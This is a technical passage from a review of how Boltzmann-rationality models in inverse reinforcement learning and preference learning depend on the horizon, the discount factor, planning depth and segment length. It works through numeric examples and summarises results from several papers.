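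The difference can grow very quickly with the horizon. Suppose two roads are equally good, but one offers a choice of two equally good lanes every minute and the other has a single lane. With ten minutes left, the soft model makes the two-lane road 1,024 times as likely as the other at any β, while optimal values make the two equally likely. Pitis's paraphrased responses caused the same problem, but here the number of near-duplicates doubles with every step. Ghosal and colleagues print the entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which agrees with the trajectory model only at β = 1. At β = 10, that weight would make the log-odds in favour of the two-lane road ten times as large.

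If drives can end at different times, longer trajectories also gain probability as a group because there are more of them. Rahme and Adams add a penalty for each step to limit this effect. They show that when step rewards are never positive, a penalty larger than the logarithm of the number of actions keeps the sum over all trajectories finite.

Skalse and Abate defend the entropy bonus with the example of a person prone to mistakes, who may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss. The bonus favours routes with many good continuations, but it never penalises a route for adding chances to make a mistake, because even a bad continuation adds to the sum. Cundy and Filan use a third kind of value, which averages over the person's future mistakes with no entropy bonus.

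To compare the three, suppose the direct train is worth 1 and the connecting route is worth 1.1 if the traveller makes the right choice at the station and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the traveller takes the connecting route 52.5% of the time under optimal values, 59.6% under soft values and 45.6% under Cundy and Filan's values. Only the last predicts the caution that Skalse and Abate describe.

The trajectory model also causes problems when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the driver meets a traffic light each minute that is equally likely to be green or red, and green is worth 2 more than red. If the model multiplies each trajectory's physical probability by the exponential of its return, then at β = 1 it predicts green 88.1% of the time, or 44 times in 50 instead of 25, as if the driver had chosen the color. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes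 such an agent as assuming that it can influence chance to a limited extent.

Gleave and Toyer show that the error can make the model predict reckless behaviour, such as taking a shortcut with an even chance of disaster when a safe path leads to the same goal. Averaging soft values over the possible outcomes at each step corrects this, because it applies the Boltzmann model only to the person's own actions. Ghosal and colleagues model demonstrations step by step because a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes are random.

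### When comparisons tell a learner more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high β but less informative at low β, even though a demonstration rules out a vast number of alternatives and a comparison rules out only one. They used simulated people in small grids of coloured tiles, where the learner had to work out how much each colour was worth. They gave the simulated person the same β for every kind of feedback and calculated how much the best available query of each kind would reduce the learner's uncertainty.

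The paper explains the reversal with a simplified choice problem. Choosing one of a few extreme options reveals a lot about the person's rewards, while choosing one of a larger number of mild options reveals little. A very noisy demonstrator usually picks a mild option because there are more of them. A comparison can offer only two extreme options, but the learner must guess which extremes to ask about, and the person may be indifferent between them.

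Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are the best feedback early in learning and that comparisons are best later, for fine-tuning. But their experiment treated every answer as a strict constraint on the rewards, which amounts to assuming an infinite β, so it could not have detected any advantage comparisons might have when people choose noisily.

Ghosal and colleagues varied β but not the horizon. The lane example suggests that the horizon matters too. Suppose the same lane is better throughout a 50-minute drive, and the learner is trying to identify it. At β = 1, either a demonstration or a comparison would almost certainly be enough. If the better lane could change from minute to minute, a demonstration would also give separate evidence about each minute, while a comparison would still have only two possible answers.

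At β = 0.05, the driver picks the better lane only 52.5% of the time, and the lane the driver uses more often is the better one in about 64% of demonstrations. When the passenger compares a drive entirely in one lane with a drive entirely in the other, the log-odds are 5, so the passenger picks the better lane 99.3% of the time. This advantage depends on the passenger's error staying the same size for the whole drive. If the passenger instead makes a separate error for each lane in each minute, the accuracy of the comparison falls to about 65%, while the demonstrations are unchanged.

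## Discounting sets the scale of the coefficient

The driver with one chance to join the motorway chose correctly 99.3% of the time with 50 minutes left, because an advantage of 0.1 per minute added up to 5. That sum weighted every minute equally. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and the same β = 1, the driver chooses correctly only 73.0% of the time.

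### A ceiling on the log-odds

Under discounting, a constant gap of d per step adds up to

d + γd + γ²d + … + γ^(T−1)·d = d(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

As T grows, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the sum approaches d/(1 − γ), which is 10d for γ = 0.9 and 100d for γ = 0.99. The log-odds therefore never exceed βd/(1 − γ), whereas without discounting they were βdT and grew without limit. For β = 1 and d = 0.1, the probability of choosing the better option is as follows.

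| Horizon T | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 65.7% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 73.0% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 73.1% | 99.8% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

The ceiling equals the undiscounted log-odds over 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, someone who discounts and compares endless drives is as reliable as someone who compares ten-minute drives without discounting. The cut-off is gradual, with the first ten steps supplying 65% of the ceiling and the first 29 supplying 95%.

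Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at a fixed β multiplies the largest log-odds by ten. In the example, the error rate on very long drives falls from about one in four to one in 22,000. Two papers with β = 1 but different discount factors can therefore imply very different human error rates.

When reward comes only at the end, discounting makes choices less reliable in longer tasks. Without discounting, a person with β = 5 picks a won chess game over a lost one 99.3% of the time, however long the games are. With γ = 0.99 per move, this falls to 98.4% for games of 20 moves and 66% for games of 200.

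### Rescaling by 1 − γ

A common remedy is to multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ. Over an infinite horizon, the weights on the steps then add up to 1, so the sum becomes a weighted average in which early steps count most. A constant gap of d per step then produces a gap of d in this average, whatever the discount factor. Multiplying β by 1 − γ instead has the same effect on the choice probabilities.

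Rescaling puts lasting differences on the same scale across values of γ, but not short-lived ones, which barely depended on γ before rescaling. The table shows what a gap of 1 per step adds up to before rescaling if it starts immediately and lasts for a given time.

| Duration of the gap | Sum at γ = 0.9 | Sum at γ = 0.99 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 6.5 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
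| 50 steps | 9.9 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 steps | 10.0 | 63.4 | 6.3 |
| Forever | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Suppose a designer has measured β = 1 at γ = 0.9 and then switches to γ = 0.99. No single β preserves the predicted accuracy for both a motorway choice with very long-lasting effects and the lane example, where a mistake reduces reward by 2 and has no further effect. If the designer lowers β to 0.1, the motorway accuracy stays at 73.1%, but the lane accuracy drops from 88.1% to 55.0%. With β left at 1, the lane accuracy doesn't change, but the motorway accuracy rises to 99.995%.

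Differences in delayed rewards are even more sensitive to γ. A reward 50 steps away counts 117 times as much at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9, so lowering β tenfold offsets only a small part of the change.

### Short-sightedness that looks like noise

Suppose a driver discounts at γ = 0.9, with β = 1, and an analyst who assumes no discounting fits β to the driver's motorway choices. The analyst gets β = 1 from choices with one minute left, 0.65 with ten minutes left, 0.20 with 50 and 0.10 with 100. On long trips the fitted β falls as 1/T, as it would for a person whose errors grow in proportion to trip length (a noise exponent of 1). If an experiment varied only trip length, the analyst could easily confuse the two. Moving a fixed difference between the options from the start of the trip to the end would distinguish them, because only the driver who discounts would care less about it.

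Sometimes no positive β fits. Suppose joining the motorway means an immediate loss of 1 from queueing, then a gain of 0.1 in each of the next 50 minutes. Without discounting, the motorway is better by 4. At γ = 0.9 it is worse by about 0.1, so the driver joins 47% of the time at β = 1 and 26% of the time at β = 10. A driver with a higher β follows their own short-sighted values more consistently, and therefore looks more irrational to an analyst who doesn't discount.

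Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a fitted β can make up for this. In their grids of coloured tiles, simulated people valued actions with a reduced γ and chose among them with β = 1. One learner assumed β = 1 and no bias. A second learner first fitted β using five demonstrations for each of four known reward functions. A third, the oracle, had an exact model of the bias. Each learner then inferred an unknown reward function from five demonstrations.

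Fitting β worked better than the default for short-sighted demonstrators, but the oracle was often much better than both. When Ghosal and colleagues combined short-sightedness with a tendency to focus on the most intense moments, the default learner lost 37% of the gap in reward between the best behaviour and random behaviour. The fitted learner lost 11% and the oracle 5%, with standard errors of about 10 percentage points. Fitting β also helped substantially for short-sighted comparisons, but even the oracle recovered the rewards well only over a narrower range of γ. For emergency stops, fitting made little difference.

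With unlimited simulated data, the best-fitting β for short-sighted people varied little across reward functions. At γ = 0.1, the fitted model matched their behaviour almost perfectly but inferred rewards less well than the oracle. Ghosal and colleagues found that nearly all candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one. One likely cause is that a low fitted β makes the model predict nearly random choices under any reward. A β that is stable and fits well can therefore be useless for learning what someone wants. This stability also applies only across rewards in grids of the same size, and the motorway example suggests that the fitted β would change with the length of the task.

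### Why an error in γ can do more damage than an error in β

If a learner can scale its rewards freely, a wrong β changes only the size of the rewards it infers, not how they rank policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. By this measure, the rewards inferred with a wrong β are at distance zero from those inferred with the correct one.

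An error in γ is different because choices never fully reveal the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when γ is known, choices don't determine an amount attached to each state, called a potential. For example, suppose a scheme pays the driver γΦ for entering a road and takes back Φ one minute later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the later charge is also worth γΦ, so the two cancel and the driver's choices cannot show whether the scheme exists. But if the learner assumes γ = 0.99 and the driver's true factor is 0.9, the payment is 0.99Φ and the charge is worth only 0.9Φ. The difference of 0.09Φ can be arbitrarily large because the data don't limit Φ.

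*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a learner needs the correct γ to be sure of finding the right optimal policies, but assumed that a nearly correct γ would give similar ones. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate show that a small error in γ doesn't guarantee a small error in the learned reward. These are worst-case results. A learner that can assign only one reward to each tile colour could not represent most of the reward functions that produce these worst cases, so its error might be much smaller.

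### Learning with a shorter horizon than the true one

A learner may do better with the wrong γ when it has little data. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who acts optimally under a true discount factor γ₀ and a learner who uses a smaller γ. They bound the value lost by following the learner's policy instead of the expert's:

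loss ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √(log(S·Π/δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)]

Here R is the largest reward per step, N the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, S the number of states, Π the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The square-root term measures overfitting and grows with γ. The other term measures the loss from planning with the wrong γ and is zero when γ = γ₀. The sum of the two terms can therefore be smallest at an intermediate γ.

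Overfitting grows partly because a larger γ lets more policies be optimal. Xu and colleagues fix which action has the highest immediate reward in each state and count the policies that could still be optimal under some reward function. At γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes that action. As γ approaches 1, later rewards can outweigh immediate ones, and with 100 states and nine actions the count can exceed 10^91. A learner with a few dozen demonstrations is very unlikely to identify the right policy.

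The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the error from using the wrong γ is already 90R, and no policy can lose more than 100R. At γ = 0.99, with 100 states and δ = 5%, the overfitting term stays above 100R until the learner has about 150,000 demonstrated pairs, even if only one policy could be optimal. The proof also has a gap, because the main text says the overfitting error shrinks as N grows, but the appendix derives one that grows with √N.

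The experiments are stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues used four grid tasks with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move:

- a 10 × 10 grid with four goals worth 1 each
- a 15 × 15 grid with six such goals
- a 10 × 10 grid with ten coloured objects worth 3 or 1
- a 10 × 10 grid where the reward depends on the distance to objects of two colours

To choose γ, they set aside 20% of the demonstrated pairs and drew 20 candidate values between 0 and γ₀ = 0.99. For each candidate, they learned a reward from the other 80% and counted the held-out states where the resulting policy disagreed with the expert. They chose the candidate with the fewest disagreements. They repeated this in ten random environments per task with a linear-programming method. They also tested maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, varying its horizon instead of γ, with a true horizon of 20 steps.

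In every task and at every amount of data, the best γ was lower, or the best horizon shorter, than the true one. Choosing the value by cross-validation worked nearly as well as the best possible choice and clearly better than using the true value. The best γ was high with very little data, lower with a moderate amount, and higher again with more. The bound doesn't predict the high γ at very little data, which Xu and colleagues attribute to extrapolation, since a large γ helps the learner infer what the expert would do in nearby states it has not observed.

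The number of starting states may confound the maximum-entropy results. Xu and colleagues kept the number of demonstrated states constant by generating more trajectories when the horizon was shorter, each from a random starting state. A learner with a horizon of 5 therefore had four times as many starting states as one with a horizon of 20, which may explain part of its advantage.

The expert in these experiments was neither short-sighted nor noisy, so a γ chosen by cross-validation does not measure how patient a person is. It still affects the scale of β. If a designer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 to avoid overfitting, the discounted value of a lasting difference in reward shrinks up to tenfold, and either β or the learned rewards must grow to explain the same choices.

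### People who do not discount exponentially

Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. These weights fall quickly at first and then slowly, and their sum grows without limit. With k = 1, a constant gap of d per step adds up to 2.9d after ten steps, 5.2d after 100 and 7.5d after 1,000. Reliability therefore keeps rising with the horizon, but very slowly.

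Hyperbolic discounting, like any non-exponential discounting, can also make preferences reverse over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

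Skalse and Abate define three versions of the Boltzmann model for such people. A resolute person keeps the weights from the start, a naïve person recalculates without expecting to change their mind, and a sophisticated person foresees the change. With β = 1, their predictions are:

| Person | Joins the gym | Exercises after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| Naïve | 73.1% | 26.9% |
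| Sophisticated | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The naïve person usually joins and then usually doesn't exercise. With the true rewards and exponential discounting, no γ and no positive β can produce that pattern, because paying for a membership and going home is always worse than going home at once. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would have to attribute the pattern to noise or conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate leave open which version fits people best.

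A learner that knows exactly how a person discounts may still be unable to identify their reward function well enough to plan for them. Suppose the learner has unlimited data on someone with k = 1 and wants to plan on their behalf with an exponential discount factor γ. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless γ = 0.5, in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length some other reward function explains the same choices but has different optimal policies. Setting γ = 0.5 matches the person's relative weights on the first two steps, but the third weights differ (1/3 for the person, 1/4 for the learner), which is enough to cause the same problem in some environments. The learner needs further assumptions about the rewards to determine which function is right.

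### Noisy planning for a limited number of steps

Skalse and Abate's results also cover people who give full weight to the next n steps and none to anything later. A driver like this would ignore a destination more than n steps away. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which instead keeps distant rewards and treats planning as noisy only for a limited number of steps ahead. The paper uses no discounting.

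RHIP first finds the best route from every road segment to the destination. It then works backwards from the values of those routes, applying the soft-value formula H times, and uses the Boltzmann formula to predict the next turn. The model describes a driver who weighs all routes for the next H steps and assumes the best route after that. With H = 0, the driver takes the best route. With H = 1, the model gives Boltzmann choice over optimal action values, and with unlimited H it becomes the maximum-entropy model.

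H limits how much soft values favor roads with many good continuations. In the earlier example of two equally good roads with 50 minutes left, the maximum-entropy model makes the two-lane road about 10^15 times as likely as the single-lane one. With H = 10, RHIP makes it 512 times as likely, however long the trip. But H does not limit differences in reward. If the motorway is better by 0.1 per minute for the rest of the trip, its total advantage still grows with the length of the trip, so a fixed β still implies more reliable choices on longer trips.

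The paper tested RHIP on a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for evaluation. In tests on smaller regions, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. The gain in accuracy was small. With the best reward model in nine metropolitan areas, RHIP exactly matched drivers' routes 50.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy and 49.9% for H = 1. The paper counts differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122, above the usual 0.05. It suggests that people may consider all routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it, but does not test this directly.

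*RHIP recovers the demonstrator's planning horizon*, from the documentation of the software package econirl, uses a simulation to test whether choices can reveal H. The simulated travellers planned noisily for one, two or three steps on a network of 25 nodes, and the best-fitting H matched the true number each time. For travellers who looked two steps ahead, the error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.013 with H = 2, 0.052 with H = 0 and 0.042 with unlimited H. But the simulation fixed the noise scale at its true value, so it doesn't show whether H and β can be estimated together.

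## Segment length in preference data

A learner can only try to infer a driver's discount factor and planning horizon, but in comparison data the designer sets how many steps each choice covers by choosing the segment length. Longer segments show the person more behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, however, they also make the person's answer easier to predict, so the learner gains less information from it.

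### How researchers cut, pair and label segments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Its agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games from people's comparisons of trajectory segments. The system draws pairs of fixed-length segments from the agent's long trajectories, about ten times as many pairs as it needs. Three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the earlier answers, predict which segment a person would prefer, and the system keeps the pairs on which their predictions differ most. The two segments in a pair generally start from different states.

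A person watches the segments as short video clips and chooses the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The system discards "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a choice for each clip. It then adjusts the reward models to make the recorded answers as likely as possible under the Boltzmann formula, with rewards summed over each clip and no explicit β.

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games (25 steps). Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. The team also tried single frames in the robot tasks and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, whereas with longer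 ones the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which that proportional growth held, so they based the choice on the raters' time, not their accuracy.

Such short clips are still used. In one of the human experiments in *STAIR* (2025), the paper's authors compared robot clips of about one second, or 20 steps.

### Why a single length hides the problem

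A rater watching 1.5 seconds of video sees the same thing whether the simulator divides it into 15 steps or 60. With the same β and the same per-step reward gap, the Boltzmann formula would make the log-odds four times as large with 60 steps. This isn't a problem in practice because the system learns a separate reward for each task, and all clips within a task have the same number of steps.

Suppose the passenger compares ten-minute clips, and one driver is smoother by 0.1 per minute. The passenger picks the smoother driver 73.1% of the time, and a learner that sets β to 1 infers a gap of 0.1 per minute. If another passenger is right equally often but compares 50-minute clips, the same learner infers a gap of 0.02 per minute. The two sets of rewards rank the drivers identically and lead to the same policy. The second fit doesn't reveal that this passenger's errors, measured in smooth minutes,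 were five times as large. Only data that combine clips of several lengths could conflict with the formula.

Christiano and colleagues then normalize the predicted rewards, whose scale they call arbitrary, to a standard deviation of 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. This removes any information about the raters' reliability that the fit had stored in the size of the rewards.

The reward scale is not entirely free even during fitting. Christiano and colleagues penalize large weights in the reward model to prevent overfitting. This penalty favours smaller rewards, which imply a less reliable rater. Knox and colleagues point out that β is no longer interchangeable with the reward scale when the learner minimizes anything besides the misfit to the answers. The weight penalty is one example.

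### How much one comparison reveals

Segment length also determines how much each answer is worth. Suppose a learner knows β and wants to estimate the per-step gap d between two drivers from repeated comparisons of T-minute drives. The passenger picks the better driver with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βdT)). If d changes slightly, p changes by βT·p(1 − p) times as much. The answers themselves vary by chance, with variance p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in an answer by squaring the sensitivity and dividing by the variance (the Fisher information):

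information about d = [βT·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = (βT)²·p(1 − p)

After n comparisons, the standard error of the best estimate of d is about 1/√(n(βT)²p(1 − p)). Here (βT)² grows with length because each added minute widens the gap, while p(1 − p) shrinks because the answer becomes more certain. For long drives, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. The table shows the result for β = 1 and d = 0.1, and its last column gives the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.02.

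| Length T | Picks the better driver | Information per comparison | Information per minute of length | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 19.7 | 1.97 | 127 |
| 15 | 81.8% | 33.6 | 2.24 | 75 |
| 24 | 91.7% | 43.9 | 1.83 | 57 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 16.6 | 0.33 | 150 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.45 | 0.0045 | 5,500 |

Each comparison gives the most information when 2/(βdT) = 2p − 1, so the best segment length is T ≈ 2.4/(βd), or 24 minutes here. If the limit is the total time people spend watching, the best length satisfies 1/(βdT) = 2p − 1, which gives T ≈ 1.5/(βd), or about 15 minutes. The passenger is wrong about 8% of the time at 24 minutes and 18% at 15 minutes. A rater who is wrong this often is much more useful for estimating the size of a gap than one who is almost never wrong.

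The figure for 100 minutes is too optimistic. A data set of 5,500 comparisons would contain 0.25 wrong answers on average, so about 78% of such data sets would contain none, and the best-fitting gap for those would be infinite.

Occasional random answers make long segments even less informative. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the best length per comparison drops from 24 minutes to about 20, and the information at 100 minutes drops from 0.45 to 0.00035. Nearly all of that 0.45 came from very rare wrong answers, which the learner can now attribute to random answering.

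A designer must already know d to use these formulas. Such a solution is called locally optimal in the theory of experimental design, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains, because the best design depends on the quantities the experiment is meant to measure. Underestimating the gap does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the designer expects a gap of 0.1 and chooses 24 minutes. If the gap is really 0.025, the clips are too short and each comparison yields about a fifth of what it would at the best length. If the gap is 0.4, the clips are too long and each comparison yields about a seventieth.

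A few near-certain answers are enough to show which driver is better, but they don't show by how much, which the learner sometimes needs. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action has a reward of 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. A person who always picks the outcome with the higher reward gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if it is 11. With a noisy rater, the proportions of the answers would differ between the two prizes.

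The best length also depends on how errors grow with clip length. If the passenger is still right 73.1% of the time at ten minutes but makes independent errors in each minute (a noise exponent of 1/2), the length that gives the most information per comparison rises from 24 minutes to about 58. For any exponent of 1/2 or more, the shortest clips give the most information per minute watched. If errors are proportional to length, a comparison yields the same information, 19.7, at every length, so there is no reason to use long clips.

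Longer clips were found to help more per clip and less per frame. In the example, errors of fixed size produce that pattern only between 15 and 24 minutes, while independent errors produce it at every length up to 58 minutes. The finding therefore fits errors that grow with clip length more easily, but it is weak evidence for them because longer clips also contain more context and more kinds of situation, which a calculation with a single unknown gap leaves out.

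### Thumbs up or down on a single segment

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove results about how segment length affects learning in a related setting. The designer divides each episode of H steps into m equal segments, and the learner receives either binary or summed feedback after each one. Binary feedback is a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's summed reward, with β equal to 1. Summed feedback is the summed reward plus random noise from every step. Du and colleagues measure regret, which is how much less total reward the learner earns over all episodes than the best policy would.

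With binary feedback, the upper bound on this loss contains the factor exp(H·r/2m), where r is the largest possible reward per step. H/m is the length of a segment, so the factor grows exponentially with segment length. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. With summed feedback, the best achievable loss does not depend on the number of segments, apart from logarithmic terms. Dividing an episode into more segments gives more observations, but each covers fewer steps. These effects cancel because only the episode's total reward matters.

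Du and colleagues attribute the problem to the flattening of the logistic curve. In the example behind their lower bound, the best action leads to a state that gives a reward of r at every step, and the other actions lead to a state that gives slightly less. If r = 0.5 and the other state gives 10% less, the rewards over a five-step segment sum to 2.5 and 2.25, and the chances of a thumbs up are 92.4% and 90.5%. Over 100 steps, the sums are 50 and 45, and both chances are indistinguishable from 100%.

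Long segments do little harm with summed feedback, which has no logistic curve, and this supports the explanation. However, the two settings also differ in their noise. The noise in a sum grows with the square root of the segment's length, while the error in a thumbs rating has a fixed size. If a rater's errors grew in proportion to length, the input to the logistic function would be roughly the same for a segment of any length, and the exponential factor would disappear. The flat part of the curve is therefore the immediate cause of the harm, but long segments reach it only because β stays constant.

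Du and colleagues simulated 100-step episodes with r = 0.5, using between 1 and 100 segments per episode. As the number of segments fell from 20 to 1, the loss grew sharply under binary feedback but barely changed under summed feedback. The simulations confirm the direction of the effect but cannot confirm the exponential rate for the longest segments, because the theoretical factor rises from about 3.5 with 20 segments to 7 × 10^10 with one, while the loss over 30,000 episodes could never exceed 3 million. The lower bound for a single segment also applies only after more than 10^21 episodes.

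A thumbs rating also saturates sooner than a comparison. If a person compared the two 100-step segments above directly, the log-odds would be 5, and they would choose the better one 99.3% of the time. A rating depends on a segment's total reward, while a comparison depends only on the difference between two segments' totals, so a designer can keep comparisons informative by pairing segments of similar quality.

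For language models, the method of Chen and colleagues keeps the compared responses close in quality by regularly updating the source of the rival responses. A weak rival would lose nearly every time, even to a response far from the best possible, so the learner would find out little about how to improve. Comparisons can therefore avoid the exponential data requirement that Du and colleagues prove for ratings, provided that the system can find close rivals.

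### What equal-length segments leave out

Comparisons between segments of equal length leave more than β undetermined. If every step's reward rises by the same constant c, the return of each T-step segment rises by cT, and the difference between two segments stays the same. Knox and colleagues prove that modeling preferences with summed reward (partial return) therefore fails to identify what a person wants in tasks that can end at different times. Suppose a van loses 1 per step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every step's reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the best policy becomes driving around forever. Comparisons of equal-length segments from the middle of trips fit both rewards equally well.

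One remedy is to fix the reward at zero after a task ends and to include clips in which it ends early. The constant then no longer cancels, because a van that arrives after one step receives it once, while one that takes three steps receives it three times. This assumes that people assign no value to the time after arrival, which may be false if the van could be making another delivery.

The problem was severe with human preferences. Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid with rewards expressed in dollars, and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each learned policy on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. Without the clips that ended early, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7, while the one learned with their regret model scored 0.999.

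Regret, as before, is the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret of a segment = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

log-odds of A over B = regret of B − regret of A

where V(s) is the most reward a person could still collect from state s. Consider two three-step clips in the delivery task. In one, the van drives towards its destination, and in the other it drives directly away. Both have a partial return of −3, so the usual model predicts even odds. The first clip has a regret of 0. In the second, each step wastes 2, one for the move and one for the move back, which gives a regret of 6 and a 99.8% chance that the person prefers the first clip.

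The regret model predicted people's answers only modestly better than the partial return model. Knox and colleagues fitted a separate reward scale for each model, which serves as β, and tested the predictions on held-out answers. The mean loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the answers people chose, so neither model predicts single answers well. The segments had three steps, so the human data do not show how reliability changes with length under either model.

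In a simulation, Knox and colleagues varied the segment length, generating segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 random actions for each of 30 random delivery grids. They used each preference model to label data sets of 3 to 3,000 pairs, then to learn from the data it had labelled, and counted how often the learned policy was nearly optimal. They measured the relation between length and success with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when every increase in length brings an increase in success.

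| Model and labels | Mean correlation with length | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, noiseless | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Partial return, Boltzmann noise | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret, noiseless | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret, Boltzmann noise | 0.47 | 0.016 |

Longer segments helped with partial return, most clearly when the labels contained no noise. The effect was small or absent with regret. Longer segments probably helped because they cover more steps and more combinations of events. More reliable answers cannot explain the strongest result, since noiseless labels are equally reliable at every length. The design held the number of comparisons constant, which favoured long segments because a data set of 20-step segments contained 20 times as many steps as one of single steps.

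Results from other simulations agree only in part. In a robot-running task, *LEMUR* (2026) compared segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps, with 300 comparisons per simulated teacher, and found that longer segments worked better, possibly because they give the learner more context. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) expected the same in a set of walking tasks, but segments of 200 and 25 steps gave comparable results in most of them. The paper suggests that this is because walking is repetitive, so a short segment already contains most of the relevant information.

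### Counting what happens after the clip

The regret model assumes that people know how the task works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe someone who wrongly believes that a grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, next to a treasure. This person prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A learner that uses the regret model with the true map would infer that the left edge itself is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy instead model preferences using the partial return plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. They prove that, under two axioms, a learner that fits both parts can separate what the person wants from what the person believes.

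An estimate of what happens after the clip also changes how the passenger's reliability depends on clip length. Suppose driver A's clip always ends on a clear road, which the passenger values at 2 more than the place where B's clip ends. If β = 1 and A earns 0.1 more reward per minute, the log-odds of preferring A are 2 + 0.1T for clips of T minutes. An analyst who counts only the reward inside the clip would fit a β of 21 to one-minute clips, 3 to ten-minute clips and 1.2 to 100-minute clips. The fitted β falls with length even though the true β is constant, much as it would for a passenger whose errors grow with length.

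It is unclear how much raters look ahead. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy cite that work as evidence that people anticipate later reward, because the learned rewards were high for behaviour that usually precedes reward. But those learned rewards came from a run with 1,400 simulated answers, which reflected only the reward inside each clip, so the anticipation must have come from the learning process and not from a person.

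Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use a similar model of preference to train a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without learning a reward. The simulated judge adds up the discounted rewards in a segment of L steps and includes an estimate of what the current policy will collect afterwards, which may be wrong by up to ν. If the judge can view N steps in total, the error in estimating a policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

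[1/(1 − γ)] × √(L·log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1)·ν

Longer segments increase the bound's first term, because a fixed number of steps then yields fewer segments to average over. They reduce the second term, because the judge's guess about the future then starts later and is discounted more. The bound, which doesn't include the logistic curve or β, therefore often favours an intermediate length, as the information calculation does, but for a different reason.

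On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Assmus and colleagues tried segments of 5 to 40 steps from 1,000-step trajectories, with six viewing budgets and 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose steadily as the budget grew. This is consistent with the bound, because a larger budget shrinks only the first term and so favors longer segments. Saturation of answers would not produce this pattern, because 1.5/(βd) does not depend on the number of comparisons.

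Assmus and colleagues also compared their method with three methods that learn from whole trajectories, varying the horizon:

| Task | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
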